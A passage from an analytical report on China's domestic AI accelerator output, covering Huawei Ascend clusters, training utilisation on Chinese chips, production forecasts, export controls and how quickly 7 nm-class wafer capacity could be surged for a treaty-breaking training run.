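The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Epoch AI expected to ship in the last quarter of 2026, extends the fast network to 8,192 Ascend 950s. That is about 4,100 H100e, so a frontier-sized run would need six or seven SuperPoDs. Huawei plans a version with 15,488 chips for late 2027.

Huawei connects the chips in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 and another layer of switches joining eight groups. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but distant chips share links with many others. Huawei can't make a network of this size non-blocking, because that would require enough switches and cables for every chip to send data to the far end of the system at full speed at the same time.

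Huawei advertises 1 TB/s per chip. Epoch AI explains that this is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, which doesn't guarantee that data will reach a distant chip that fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the links out of each 1,024-chip group could carry a quarter of what its chips can send. If every chip sent equal amounts to all the others, seven-eighths of the traffic would have to leave its group, and each chip could average only about 0.29 TB/s. The real figure could be higher or lower, and Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth between distant chips or between the two halves of the system.

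A developer can avoid much of the congestion by keeping the heaviest traffic within a rack. Expert parallelism may also suit the SuperPoD because it sends many tiny messages, so latency matters more than bandwidth. But performance then depends heavily on the software that assigns work to the chips.

### Sunway

By 2022, Chinese researchers had joined many weak processors to train large models. The BaGuaLu project trained mixture-of-experts models on China's new Sunway supercomputer, a scientific machine built from domestic processors that analysts place in the 14 nm class. Using more than 37 million processor cores, it trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ operations a second. The researchers also showed that the machine could hold and train a model with 174 trillion parameters.

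BaGuaLu showed that software could spread one model across an entire supercomputer of this kind. It didn't produce a finished model that competed with the best of its time, and its enormous parameter counts are a poor guide to training compute. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, the machine did about as much work as 2,500 H100s at 40% utilisation. In 180 days it would have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a sixth of a frontier-sized run today. A national supercomputer of 14 nm-class processors could therefore exceed a low treaty limit but not match the frontier.

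### Models pretrained on Chinese chips

Pretraining, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is the hardest test of a cluster because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks or months. Five of the main cases are:

| Model | Date | Parameters (total / active) | Chips | Tokens | Reported MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 billion / 135 billion | 8,192 Ascends | 13.2 trillion | 52% |
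| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | 718 billion / 39 billion | about 6,000 Ascends | – | 30% |
| TeleChat3-MoE (largest) | December 2025 | 1.1 trillion / – | 8,192 Ascends | – | – |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion / 48 billion | 50,000, maker not named | over 35 trillion | – |
| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | 285 billion / 17 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | – | – |

Pangu Ultra is the best-documented success. Its MFU was about 43% after the team tuned the pipeline, and over 52% after they also merged small operations and overlapped communication with computation. But Pangu Ultra is a dense model, so every token passes through all of its parameters. This gives the chips large, regular multiplications and avoids the communication needed to route tokens between experts.

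The Pangu team's next model was a mixture of experts, and the chips were much harder to keep busy. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascends, which the team raised to 30.0% on about 6,000. The team first gathered data between servers and then distributed the tokens within each server, so less traffic used the slow links. They also moved experts between chips to even out the workloads.

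The 30% MFU may be too high. At the reported 1.46 million tokens a second, the formula above gives about 57 TFLOP/s per chip. The team designed the model for the Ascend 910B, whose peak is 295 TFLOP/s according to *Ascend to Science* (2026) and 376 according to *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026). MFU would then be 15% to 19%. The team probably also counted the operations that compare tokens with one another, which the formula leaves out.

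China Telecom and Huawei then trained a model with more than a trillion parameters. In *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues describe training the largest TeleChat3 model from start to finish on 8,192 Ascend chips. They claim high utilisation but give no figure.

### LongCat-2.0 and the other models of 2026

LongCat-2.0, a model from the food delivery company Meituan, is the strongest evidence that Chinese chips can support a large pretraining run. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card states that the company did the full training run on "AI ASIC superpods" without having to return to an earlier saved version. *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* (The Standard) cites a company statement that the run used 50,000 chips. Meituan doesn't name the supplier, but *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports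 that the company used Huawei's communication library, which suggests the chips were Ascends. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* (xyzlabs) notes that observers widely infer they were 910C-class chips.

With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, the run took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly the same as Pangu Ultra but only a tenth of a frontier-sized run. If the cluster had 50,000 complete 910Cs, equal to 40,000 H100e, it could complete a frontier-sized run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months at 25% utilisation. If Meituan counted each die separately, it would take about eight months.

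Meituan says that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million, and the chips were 910Cs, the average MFU was at most 8% if Meituan counted each 910C as one accelerator, or 15% if it counted each die. These are rough estimates because the total may include experiments, and the simple formula leaves out much of the work of training on very long documents. They suggest that a run without serious failures can still be inefficient. xyzlabs reports that Meituan improved its MFU by a factor of 1.5 and cut daily failures by more than 70%, but gives no starting values.

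The evidence on China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview is weaker. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company pretrained it on 8,192 Huawei 910C chips and calls it the largest open model trained entirely on Chinese hardware and software. But LongCat-2.0 and the largest TeleChat3 model are several times larger. *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the developers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the chip.

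*Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (Zhang, 2026) mentions a cluster of 10,000 domestic accelerators for Spark-X2.6, iFlytek's 293-billion-parameter model. That cluster runs the finished model, so its size is not evidence about training. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model trained on non-Huawei accelerators from the Chinese company Sugon. Together, those accelerators had about 80 PFLOP/s, the peak speed of roughly 80 H100s.

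In these reports, a "domestic" chip is one designed by a Chinese company. Many 910Cs contain foreign dies and memory, so a training run on them tests Huawei's designs, networks and software, but not China's ability to manufacture the chips.

### Refining DeepSeek's model

Shen reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used Chinese chips only to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, so the model should not be counted as another success in pretraining on such chips. A separate team later used Ascends for post-training, which adjusts a finished model with much less data. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs.

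*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, is useful mainly for its measurements of where the chips' time went. It reports an MFU of 11.67% on CloudMatrix with publicly available settings, with communication taking 52% of the chips' working time. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for 25 percentage points of that, the pipeline for 19, and expert parallelism for only 8, which suggests that CloudMatrix's fast network handled expert-parallel traffic well.

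Limited memory caused part of the delay. With 64 GB per die, the simplest way to fit the model was to split each matrix across four dies, which increased communication between them. The team moved some of the data structures used in training to the servers' ordinary memory and then split each matrix across only two dies.

Some of the calculations also ran inefficiently. DeepSeek's model skips most comparisons between distant tokens, which saves arithmetic but requires irregular access to memory. The Ascends' arithmetic circuits were mostly idle during this work, although they were over 90% busy during the large multiplications. Each training step also launched more than 200,000 small programs on the chips, over half of which finished in under 20 microseconds. The team rewrote the slowest programs and combined many of the small ones. Together with the changes to communication and memory, this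 raised the MFU to 34.22%.

### DeepSeek's failed run and Huawei's software

DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascends. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The failure is evidence of how difficult it is for an outside laboratory to move its work to Huawei's software. It doesn't show that Ascends can't sustain a long run, since Huawei's own team had trained Pangu Ultra on them.

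That software is CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. CANN includes a library of common operations, a compiler and a library for communication between chips, as *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA.

Some faults are hard to anticipate. Before one large run, the TeleChat3 developers found that the same model learned differently on two kinds of hardware, and traced the difference to how the software applied one routine adjustment to the parameters. They also found that the Ascends kept slowing down to save power, because the model's many short operations made the chips appear idle. Changing the firmware made training on 4,096 chips 25% to 30% faster.

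CANN has improved since the R2 attempt. Version 9.1.0, released in 2026, includes combined operations for mHC, a new way of connecting layers that DeepSeek-V4 uses. The Shenzhen team had found that mHC was breaking up into many small steps. In tests on a 910C server, *cmHC* (2026) found that its own combined operation for a variant of mHC ran the forward pass more than four times as fast as doing the same calculation in separate steps.

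But the tools are uneven. Triton, a popular language for writing such operations, still produced code so slow on Ascends under CANN 9.0 that *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* excluded it from the comparison. AI may help close the gap, since the Shenzhen team used an AI agent to rewrite its slowest programs.

DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still trained largely on Nvidia chips in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but to run its models rather than train them. This shows which chips laboratories prefer for training when they have a choice. A state attempting a breakout might not have that choice, and it could assign Huawei's best engineers to a single training run.

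### What utilisation is realistic?

A state training a large mixture-of-experts model on Ascends should probably plan to use 20% to 35% of the chips' peak compute after months of tuning. The two best published figures for such models are 30% and 34%, but the first looks lower when calculated with the simple formula, and the second comes from post-training on about 1,000 chips. A first attempt may get only 12% to 19%, judging by what both teams measured before they optimised their systems. Pangu Ultra reached 52%, but it uses all its parameters for every token, so a state that copied it would give up the efficiency of a mixture of experts.

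| Utilisation | H100e for 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days |
|---|---|
| 12% | 54,000 |
| 20% | 33,000 |
| 25% | 26,000 |
| 35% | 19,000 |

The earlier assumption of 25% utilisation therefore remains reasonable for Chinese chips. A more cautious assumption of 15% would raise the requirement to 43,000 H100e. No developer has published the utilisation of a 10²⁶ FLOP run on Chinese chips, and all the measurements here come from the Ascend 910 series, on at most 8,192 chips. A frontier-sized run would need several times as many chips and would lose more time to failures and slow links.

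## How many accelerators has China made at home, and what is forecast?

A frontier-sized training run needs only 43,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), even at a cautious 15% utilisation. Huawei has made several times that much compute every year since 2024, but before 2026 almost none of it came from chips with both logic and memory made in China. Such chips probably account for 380,000 to 500,000 H100e in 2026, and most of them use slower memory.

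### Huawei's output since 2024

Huawei doesn't publish shipment numbers, so the figures below are outside estimates. The chip counts for 2024 and 2025 come from Patel and colleagues, and both the chip count and the H100e figure for 2026 come from Epoch AI. The H100e figures for 2024 and 2025 assume that a 910B is worth 0.3 to 0.4 H100e and a 910C is worth 0.8.

| Year | Ascend chips | H100e | Reliance on foreign parts |
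|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | 150,000–200,000 | Nearly all the HBM; many logic dies |
| 2025 | 805,000 | about 575,000 | Nearly all the HBM; many logic dies |
| 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 880,000 | HBM in about 510,000 chips; some logic dies |

Between 2025 and 2026 the number of chips nearly doubled, but their total computing power rose by only about half, because most of the 2026 chips are 950s, which are over a third slower than the 910Cs that made up most of the 2025 total. McGuire pointed out in late 2025 that Huawei's next chip would be weaker than its best existing one. McGuire suspected that SMIC was struggling, and that TSMC might have made most or even all of the dies in the earlier chips.

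The TSMC die bank was large enough to cover the output of those two years, even after packaging losses. Patel and colleagues say that some of the dies came from SMIC, but those years' output is still poor evidence of what SMIC can make.

The estimate for 2026 is a better test of Chinese production but is less certain. Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, and Epoch AI's figure for them comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Another 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM. According to Downing, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. If those 950DTs slip into 2027, the total for 2026 falls to about 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100e.

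Huawei itself has given only a rough indication of how many accelerators it has made. In September 2026 David Wang, one of its rotating chairmen, said the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", or linked systems of many chips, to more than 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Wang didn't give their sizes, but if they were all CloudMatrix 384s, they would contain about 384,000 accelerators, which is well within the estimates.

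### Cambricon and the other designers

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI compute China produces. China would then produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, including 220,000 from other designers.

Cambricon is probably the largest of these. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that the company aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, which implies at most about 165,000 in 2025. Up to 300,000 of the 2026 chips would be its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. SMIC makes them on its N+2 process, with yields of about 20% on the largest dies, and Cambricon also needs scarce HBM. Its growth could therefore come partly at Huawei's expense.

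Cambricon's target is also hard to reconcile with the national total. Half a million chips worth only 0.44 H100e each would account for the whole 220,000 H100e. Either Cambricon's average chip is weaker than that, the company will miss its target, or Huawei's share is below 80%.

Smaller designers include Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX. Ma reports that MetaX began mass production of its C600 in May 2026 using an entirely domestic manufacturing process, but does not give a production volume.

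Market shares suggest faster progress than these production figures do, but Chinese suppliers can gain share without making more chips if foreign sales fall. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers to take 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025. Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would take another 23%, and the foreign share would fall from 34% to 21%.

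Sales of foreign chips to China could still be large. The US government approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If they were all H200s, which have the same peak speed as an H100, they would match Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026. However, approved chips aren't necessarily delivered. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s were not allowed into the country.

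### Why earlier forecasts were too low

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the senior US official for export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year (*Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025*, 2025). He also warned against a false sense of security because China was catching up quickly (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Current estimates are four times his figure.

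Other forecasts were closer but still low. McGuire cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips in 2025. McGuire's own assumption, which was deliberately aggressive, was 800,000. Patel and colleagues had published almost exactly that number three months earlier. McGuire says their firm, SemiAnalysis, forecast only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but probably confused this with its forecast for 2026.

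The low forecasts seem to have left out the stockpiles. SemiAnalysis had calculated that the TSMC dies alone were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Kessler's figure may have been closer to the number of accelerators with SMIC dies, but it understated how many accelerators China would have in total.

Patel and colleagues expected output to fall to between 250,000 and 300,000 910Cs in 2026, because they thought Chinese HBM could support only that many. But Huawei turned to slower memory for half of its planned output, and its foreign memory seems to have lasted longer than they expected.

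CNAS made a similar error in January 2026, when it forecast that China as a whole would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s that year. It averaged the SemiAnalysis forecast with a Bloomberg forecast of 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 910Ds. CNAS assumed the 910D would be about as fast as an H100. It warned that production could be much higher if China solved its HBM shortage, but Huawei instead avoided the shortage in many of its chips.

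In June testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) cited a still lower estimate from IFP of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026. Converted at 8-bit speed, that is about 140,000 to 360,000 H100e, so even the top of the range is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

In both years, the least accurate forecasters seem to have assumed that the scarcest Chinese-made part would limit total output. Huawei got around that limit with stockpiles in 2025 and partly with a redesigned chip in 2026. A government planning a breakout would have at least as much reason to look for substitutes as Huawei did.

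### Forecasts to 2030

The table gives the main forecasts in H100e, counting an Ascend 950 as half an H100. The CNAS figure covers all of China, while the others cover only Huawei.

| Forecast | 2026 | Later years | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 200,000–240,000 | – | Chinese HBM only, no smuggling |
| McGuire, median case | 650,000 | 1 million in 2027 | 1 million chips in 2026, 2 million in 2027 |
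| McGuire, high case | 1.3 million | 2 million in 2027 | Twice the median case |
| CNAS, January 2026 | 390,000 | – | Average of SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg |
| IFP, cited by Feith | 140,000–360,000 | – | Converted from B300-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 880,000 | – | Includes slower memory, stockpiles and smuggling |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | About 1 million in 2028; 12–18 million in 2030 | Rapid growth in Chinese HBM |

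Epoch AI's two rows are not directly comparable. The forecast of about a million H100e in 2028 leaves out accelerators with slower memory, because nothing in Huawei's published plans indicated that it would keep making them. Huawei has since added a 960PR to its plans. If that chip uses slower memory, as the 950PR apparently does, total output in 2028 could be much higher than the forecast based on Chinese HBM alone.

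The 2030 forecast warrants more caution because its optimistic figure for China's DRAM production, 2 million wafers a month, implies an 18-fold increase in HBM wafers from the end of 2026. With the lower estimate of 1.4 million wafers a month, the same calculation would give roughly 8 to 13 million H100e.

The accelerators would also need logic dies. At 16.5 H100e per wafer, a figure based on better yields than SMIC probably has today, 12 to 18 million H100e would take 60,000 to 90,000 wafers a month. That is three to four and a half times the 7 nm-class capacity that CSIS reported. To meet the forecast, China would have to expand both memory and logic production very quickly.

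### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei's roadmap includes launch dates and speeds but no volumes. In September 2025, the company planned to release the Ascend 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth quarter, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028 (Fortune, 2025). The 950PR was in mass production by the first quarter of 2026, so Huawei met the first date.

A year later, Huawei split the 960 into two chips and moved both release dates up. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR is due in the third quarter. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR's 4-bit speed will be twice what observers had expected. According to Ma, Huawei plans a new generation every year through 2029.

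Faster designs don't remove the shortage of parts. Huawei admitted at the same event that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The 960DT needs so much more memory than the 950DT that launching it early could reduce the number of accelerators Huawei makes.

Nvidia is also improving its chips faster than Huawei is. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in speed per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. A week after Huawei's announcement, Somala and Bye (2026) still estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total compute output was about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

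### A small share can be a large amount

Most of these forecasts come from a debate about whether Huawei can compete with Nvidia, so they emphasise Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts this at under 4% in 2026, and at no more than 6% at the extremes of its estimates. The percentage can fall even while Huawei's production grows quickly. In McGuire's high case, production rises from about 640,000 H100e in 2025 to 2 million in 2027, but falls from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's.

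A share is the right measure for a state trying to keep pace with rivals who are still building, but the absolute amount of compute matters more under a fixed cap. At 25% utilisation, Huawei's 880,000 H100e could support about 34 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The million H100e that Epoch AI forecasts for 2028 would be 1% of Nvidia's output, but twice the size of the covert project in *Plan A*.

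If a cap stopped new production elsewhere, the useful comparisons for China's output would be the cap's limit and the compute other states already had, rather than Nvidia's annual output. China's compute also accumulates from year to year. Huawei's output from 2024 to 2026 adds up to about 1.6 million H100e, most of which should still work for several years.

China's share of total compute still matters if a cap lets monitored compute keep growing, because a Chinese programme with a few per cent of the total would be less likely to overtake the others.

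### Do export controls slow production or hasten it?

Patel and colleagues make the most specific case that export controls slow production. They calculate that with enough HBM for all of China's advanced logic capacity, Huawei would have made about 1.2 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and would make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Even Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is less than a third of that.

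The figure of 5 million is probably too high. Making that many would take at least 10 million good logic dies, or more than 50,000 wafers a month at the 16 good dies per wafer that CSIS reported. CSIS counted only 20,000 wafers a month on the 7 nm line. But logic capacity is limited partly because of the controls on chipmaking equipment, so this correction lowers the estimated effect of the memory controls more than that of the controls as a whole.

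Complaints about shortages are weaker evidence. Feith says Chinese AI companies routinely acknowledge that they lack compute, and Huawei can't meet demand. But McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely meet American demand, so a shortage alone doesn't show that controls caused it.

Some argue that controls hasten Chinese production by spurring investment. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Epoch AI suggests that controls may also improve Huawei's software by pushing Chinese laboratories onto its Ascend chips, where they find faults that Huawei can then fix, much as Nvidia has improved its own software by working with leading AI companies.

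Foreign equipment makers make a related argument against a ban on servicing their machines in China. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, they say that Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work and that foreign companies would no longer be able to see what Chinese factories were doing. In early 2025, Rhodium Group thought US policymakers had already accepted that the controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance.

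It is hard to tell how much of this investment the controls caused. Patel and colleagues point out that China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls. Beijing has also discouraged imports that Washington allows, and CNAS thinks this helps domestic producers keep growing. So Chinese companies would have some reason to buy Ascends even without US controls.

The two sides are partly describing different controls. Restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Chinese ones, while restrictions on equipment and HBM limit how many China can make. As long as parts are scarce, extra demand can't add many accelerators. The record through 2026 therefore supports the view that the controls together have reduced production so far. In the longer run, the investment they encourage could outweigh that effect if it produces replacements for the restricted machines and memory.

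Patel and colleagues expect China to keep expanding its chip factories until it is self-sufficient, so selling it more foreign chips would add to its stock but probably wouldn't weaken those factories.

Overestimates of Huawei have already influenced this policy. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a press report that White House officials, when deciding to allow H200 sales, found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. That compares single systems and doesn't account for how many each company can build. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

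Underestimates can mislead too. CNAS calculated that the US rules would let China buy the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, more than twice what it forecast China would produce. By Epoch AI's later estimate, Huawei alone will make the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s in 2026.

The US has since restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. The Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November 2026, according to Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had relied on such access. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that ByteDance could rent Nvidia's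 Blackwell chips from providers such as Oracle and Google.

Tao cites Chinese analysts who expect tighter controls to partly limit access to advanced computing, but they think demand for affordable AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips. Tao also cites a CNBC report that less access to Nvidia chips and limits on copying American models could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. Both could happen, because Chinese companies may order more Ascends long before Huawei can supply them. The rule should have little direct effect on a breakout, since foreign governments could cut off rented chips as soon as they discovered the breakout.

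Enforcement of the export controls is still uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At about 1.5 kW per chip including overhead, that would be a million H100s, more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, expects Washington to settle somewhere between making deals with Beijing and enforcing the controls strictly.

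## How fast could production be surged?

China uses only part of its 7 nm-class production for AI accelerators, so a government attempting a breakout could raise accelerator output several times over without building a new factory. But SMIC apparently needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished accelerators, so the increase would be delayed.

### From the decision to a running cluster

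| Stage | Likely time in China | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| New design and trial batch, if needed | about 18 months | – |
| Logic wafers | 6 months | A finished design |
| HBM | 5 months, from memory wafer to finished accelerator | Logic dies, at the packaging stage |
| Packaging and module assembly | 2 months | Logic dies and memory |
| Data centre and power | 4 to 12 months or more | – |
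| Installing the last accelerators | 1 month (assumed) | All of the above |

3dtested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports the bank JPMorgan's estimate that Ascend chips take eight months to produce, with six months for SMIC to process the wafer and two for packaging and module assembly. The comparable time at TSMC is four or five months, with 90 to 100 days for the wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging. Comparing the eight months with "three months at TSMC" is misleading because the TSMC figure covers only the wafer.

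TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* confirms that making 7 nm chips without EUV takes longer. But multipatterning can't fully explain SMIC's six months, because TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV and took less time. 3dtested suggests that SMIC may have too few good scanners (the machines that project the pattern), or slower and less automated factories. If so, wafers probably spend much of the six months waiting for a machine. The number of wafers inside a factory is the number started each month multiplied by the months each one stays, so a line that starts 20,000 a month and keeps each for six months holds about 120,000. A government could get the first accelerator wafers in less than eight months by moving them to the front of every queue, but this would delay phone chips.

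A state without a design would need much longer. After the year or more of design work, engineers send the layout to a mask maker, a step called tape-out, and normally run a trial batch to find mistakes. The trial would take another six months at SMIC's pace, but skipping it would put the whole first production run at risk. A state that also lacked a 7 nm-class process would have to develop one. eeNews Europe's *SMIC process is 7nm says Tech Insights* reports that moving from 14 or 16 nm to 7 nm took SMIC two years, TSMC three and Samsung five. China is past both delays, since SMIC already makes the Ascend 950.

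Memory production and data center construction can proceed while the logic wafers are being made, although the fastest gigawatt-scale site now planned will take 12 months to build. Operators can also install racks as accelerators arrive, so only the last batch adds to the total time. One month for that batch may be optimistic. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip racks, and Huawei's SuperPoD has more than 100 times as many chips.

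### How many 7 nm-class wafers can China make?

Estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

| Source | What it covers | Wafers a month | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | SMIC's 7 nm line | 20,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia, early 2026 | All of China, "relatively advanced" chips | under 20,000 | 100,000 in one to two years, and 500,000 more by 2030 |

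The output figures in Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* are almost certainly monthly, although neither that report nor TrendForce's February summary of it, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), specifies the period. An annual output of 20,000 wafers would be under 1,700 a month, less than Huawei's accelerators alone require.

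The two estimates differ in scope, which makes their disagreement worse. Nikkei Asia's estimate covers the whole country, while Patel and colleagues' covers only SMIC, so Nikkei Asia's should be larger.

Part of the gap may arise because Patel and colleagues forecast how many wafers SMIC would be able to start, while Nikkei's sources described what China was producing. With a six-month production time, wafers finished in February 2026 were started the previous August. If SMIC's capacity grew steadily from 20,000 to 45,000 during 2025, it was about 36,000 in August, so the delay explains roughly a third of the gap. The rest could come from machines that SMIC had installed but not yet brought up to full production. Patel and colleagues may also have counted 14 nm equipment that SMIC could use for 7 nm, or their forecast may have been too high.

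Known products fit the lower figure better. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which take about 4,500 wafers a month at 20 chips per wafer. An illustrative 40 million Huawei phone processors a year would take about 10,000 more. Cambricon's target of 500,000 accelerators adds perhaps 2,600, assuming one large die each and 16 good dies per wafer. The total is around 17,000 wafers a month. A large surplus is also hard to reconcile with the shortage reported in July, when *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Patel and colleagues, however, had expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

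So 20,000 wafers a month is a cautious estimate of capacity in late 2026. A surge could begin by moving wafers from phone processors to accelerators. JPMorgan expected Chinese factories to make 800,000 to 850,000 large dies for Huawei in 2026, which at 16 good dies per wafer also comes to a little over 4,000 wafers a month. Huawei's accelerators therefore use less than a quarter of even the lower capacity estimate. Patel and colleagues explain that phone processors have been better business for SMIC because small dies yield well, and that the allocation could change quickly. Huawei's newest phone chip and the Ascend 950 both use N+3, so switching those lines would mostly mean changing the masks. The main drawback would be fewer phones, because SMIC has few idle machines.

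### What limits new capacity?

Adding 80,000 wafers a month to reach the 100,000-wafer target would take about 21 immersion scanners, if each scanner makes 150,000 exposures a month and each wafer needs 40. At that rate, one scanner could support 3,750 wafers a month. If the scanners ran at half that speed, it would take 43. These estimates are rough, and neither assumption is a published figure for SMIC, but the four lowest wiring layers alone seem to need 14 or 15 exposures per wafer.

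China has bought far more than that. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) reports that ASML sold 70% of its immersion DUV systems to Chinese buyers in 2024. ASML sells about 130 of these systems a year, so China's share was about 90. Most presumably went to memory makers and mature-node foundries, so getting scanners into factories that can run a 7 nm-class process is a bigger problem for China than a national shortage of them.

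The export rules partly explain this. They bar the most advanced immersion machines from all of China, but bar less advanced ones, such as ASML's NXT:1980Di, only from particular companies. 3dtested describes the NXT:1980Di as off limits to SMIC, while Patel and colleagues say that some SMIC sites may receive NXT:1980 machines. They add that these machines can make 7 nm-class chips if a subsidy covers the cost of poor yield and slow output.

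Other companies are therefore important to the expansion. Huawei has spent more than $9 billion on tools, both to use and to copy, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that its affiliated factories could outproduce SMIC in 2026. A few months later, Nikkei Asia described much more modest progress. Of the Huawei affiliates, PengXinWei was running development and pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao was still only aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Hua Hong, previously a maker of mature chips, was joining SMIC's effort with technical help from Huawei. These companies might add a lot of capacity by 2028, but a breakout in the next year would rely mainly on SMIC.

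Scanners are also only one requirement. An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei Asia that a very fast ramp remains difficult with so many equipment restrictions in place. Even if the Chinese target of five domestic immersion scanners a year were met and the machines worked as well as ASML's, each year's scanners would support only about 19,000 more wafers a month. Staff at a new factory would also have to learn the process, and getting decent yields from quadruple patterning could take years, according to 3dtested.

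If China did reach 100,000 wafers a month, those wafers could provide about 12 million H100e a year at today's yields, roughly half of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. But supplying those accelerators with HBM would take more than 600,000 memory wafers a month, nearly twice as many as CXMT processes for all types of memory combined.

### Foreign servicing and the MATCH Act

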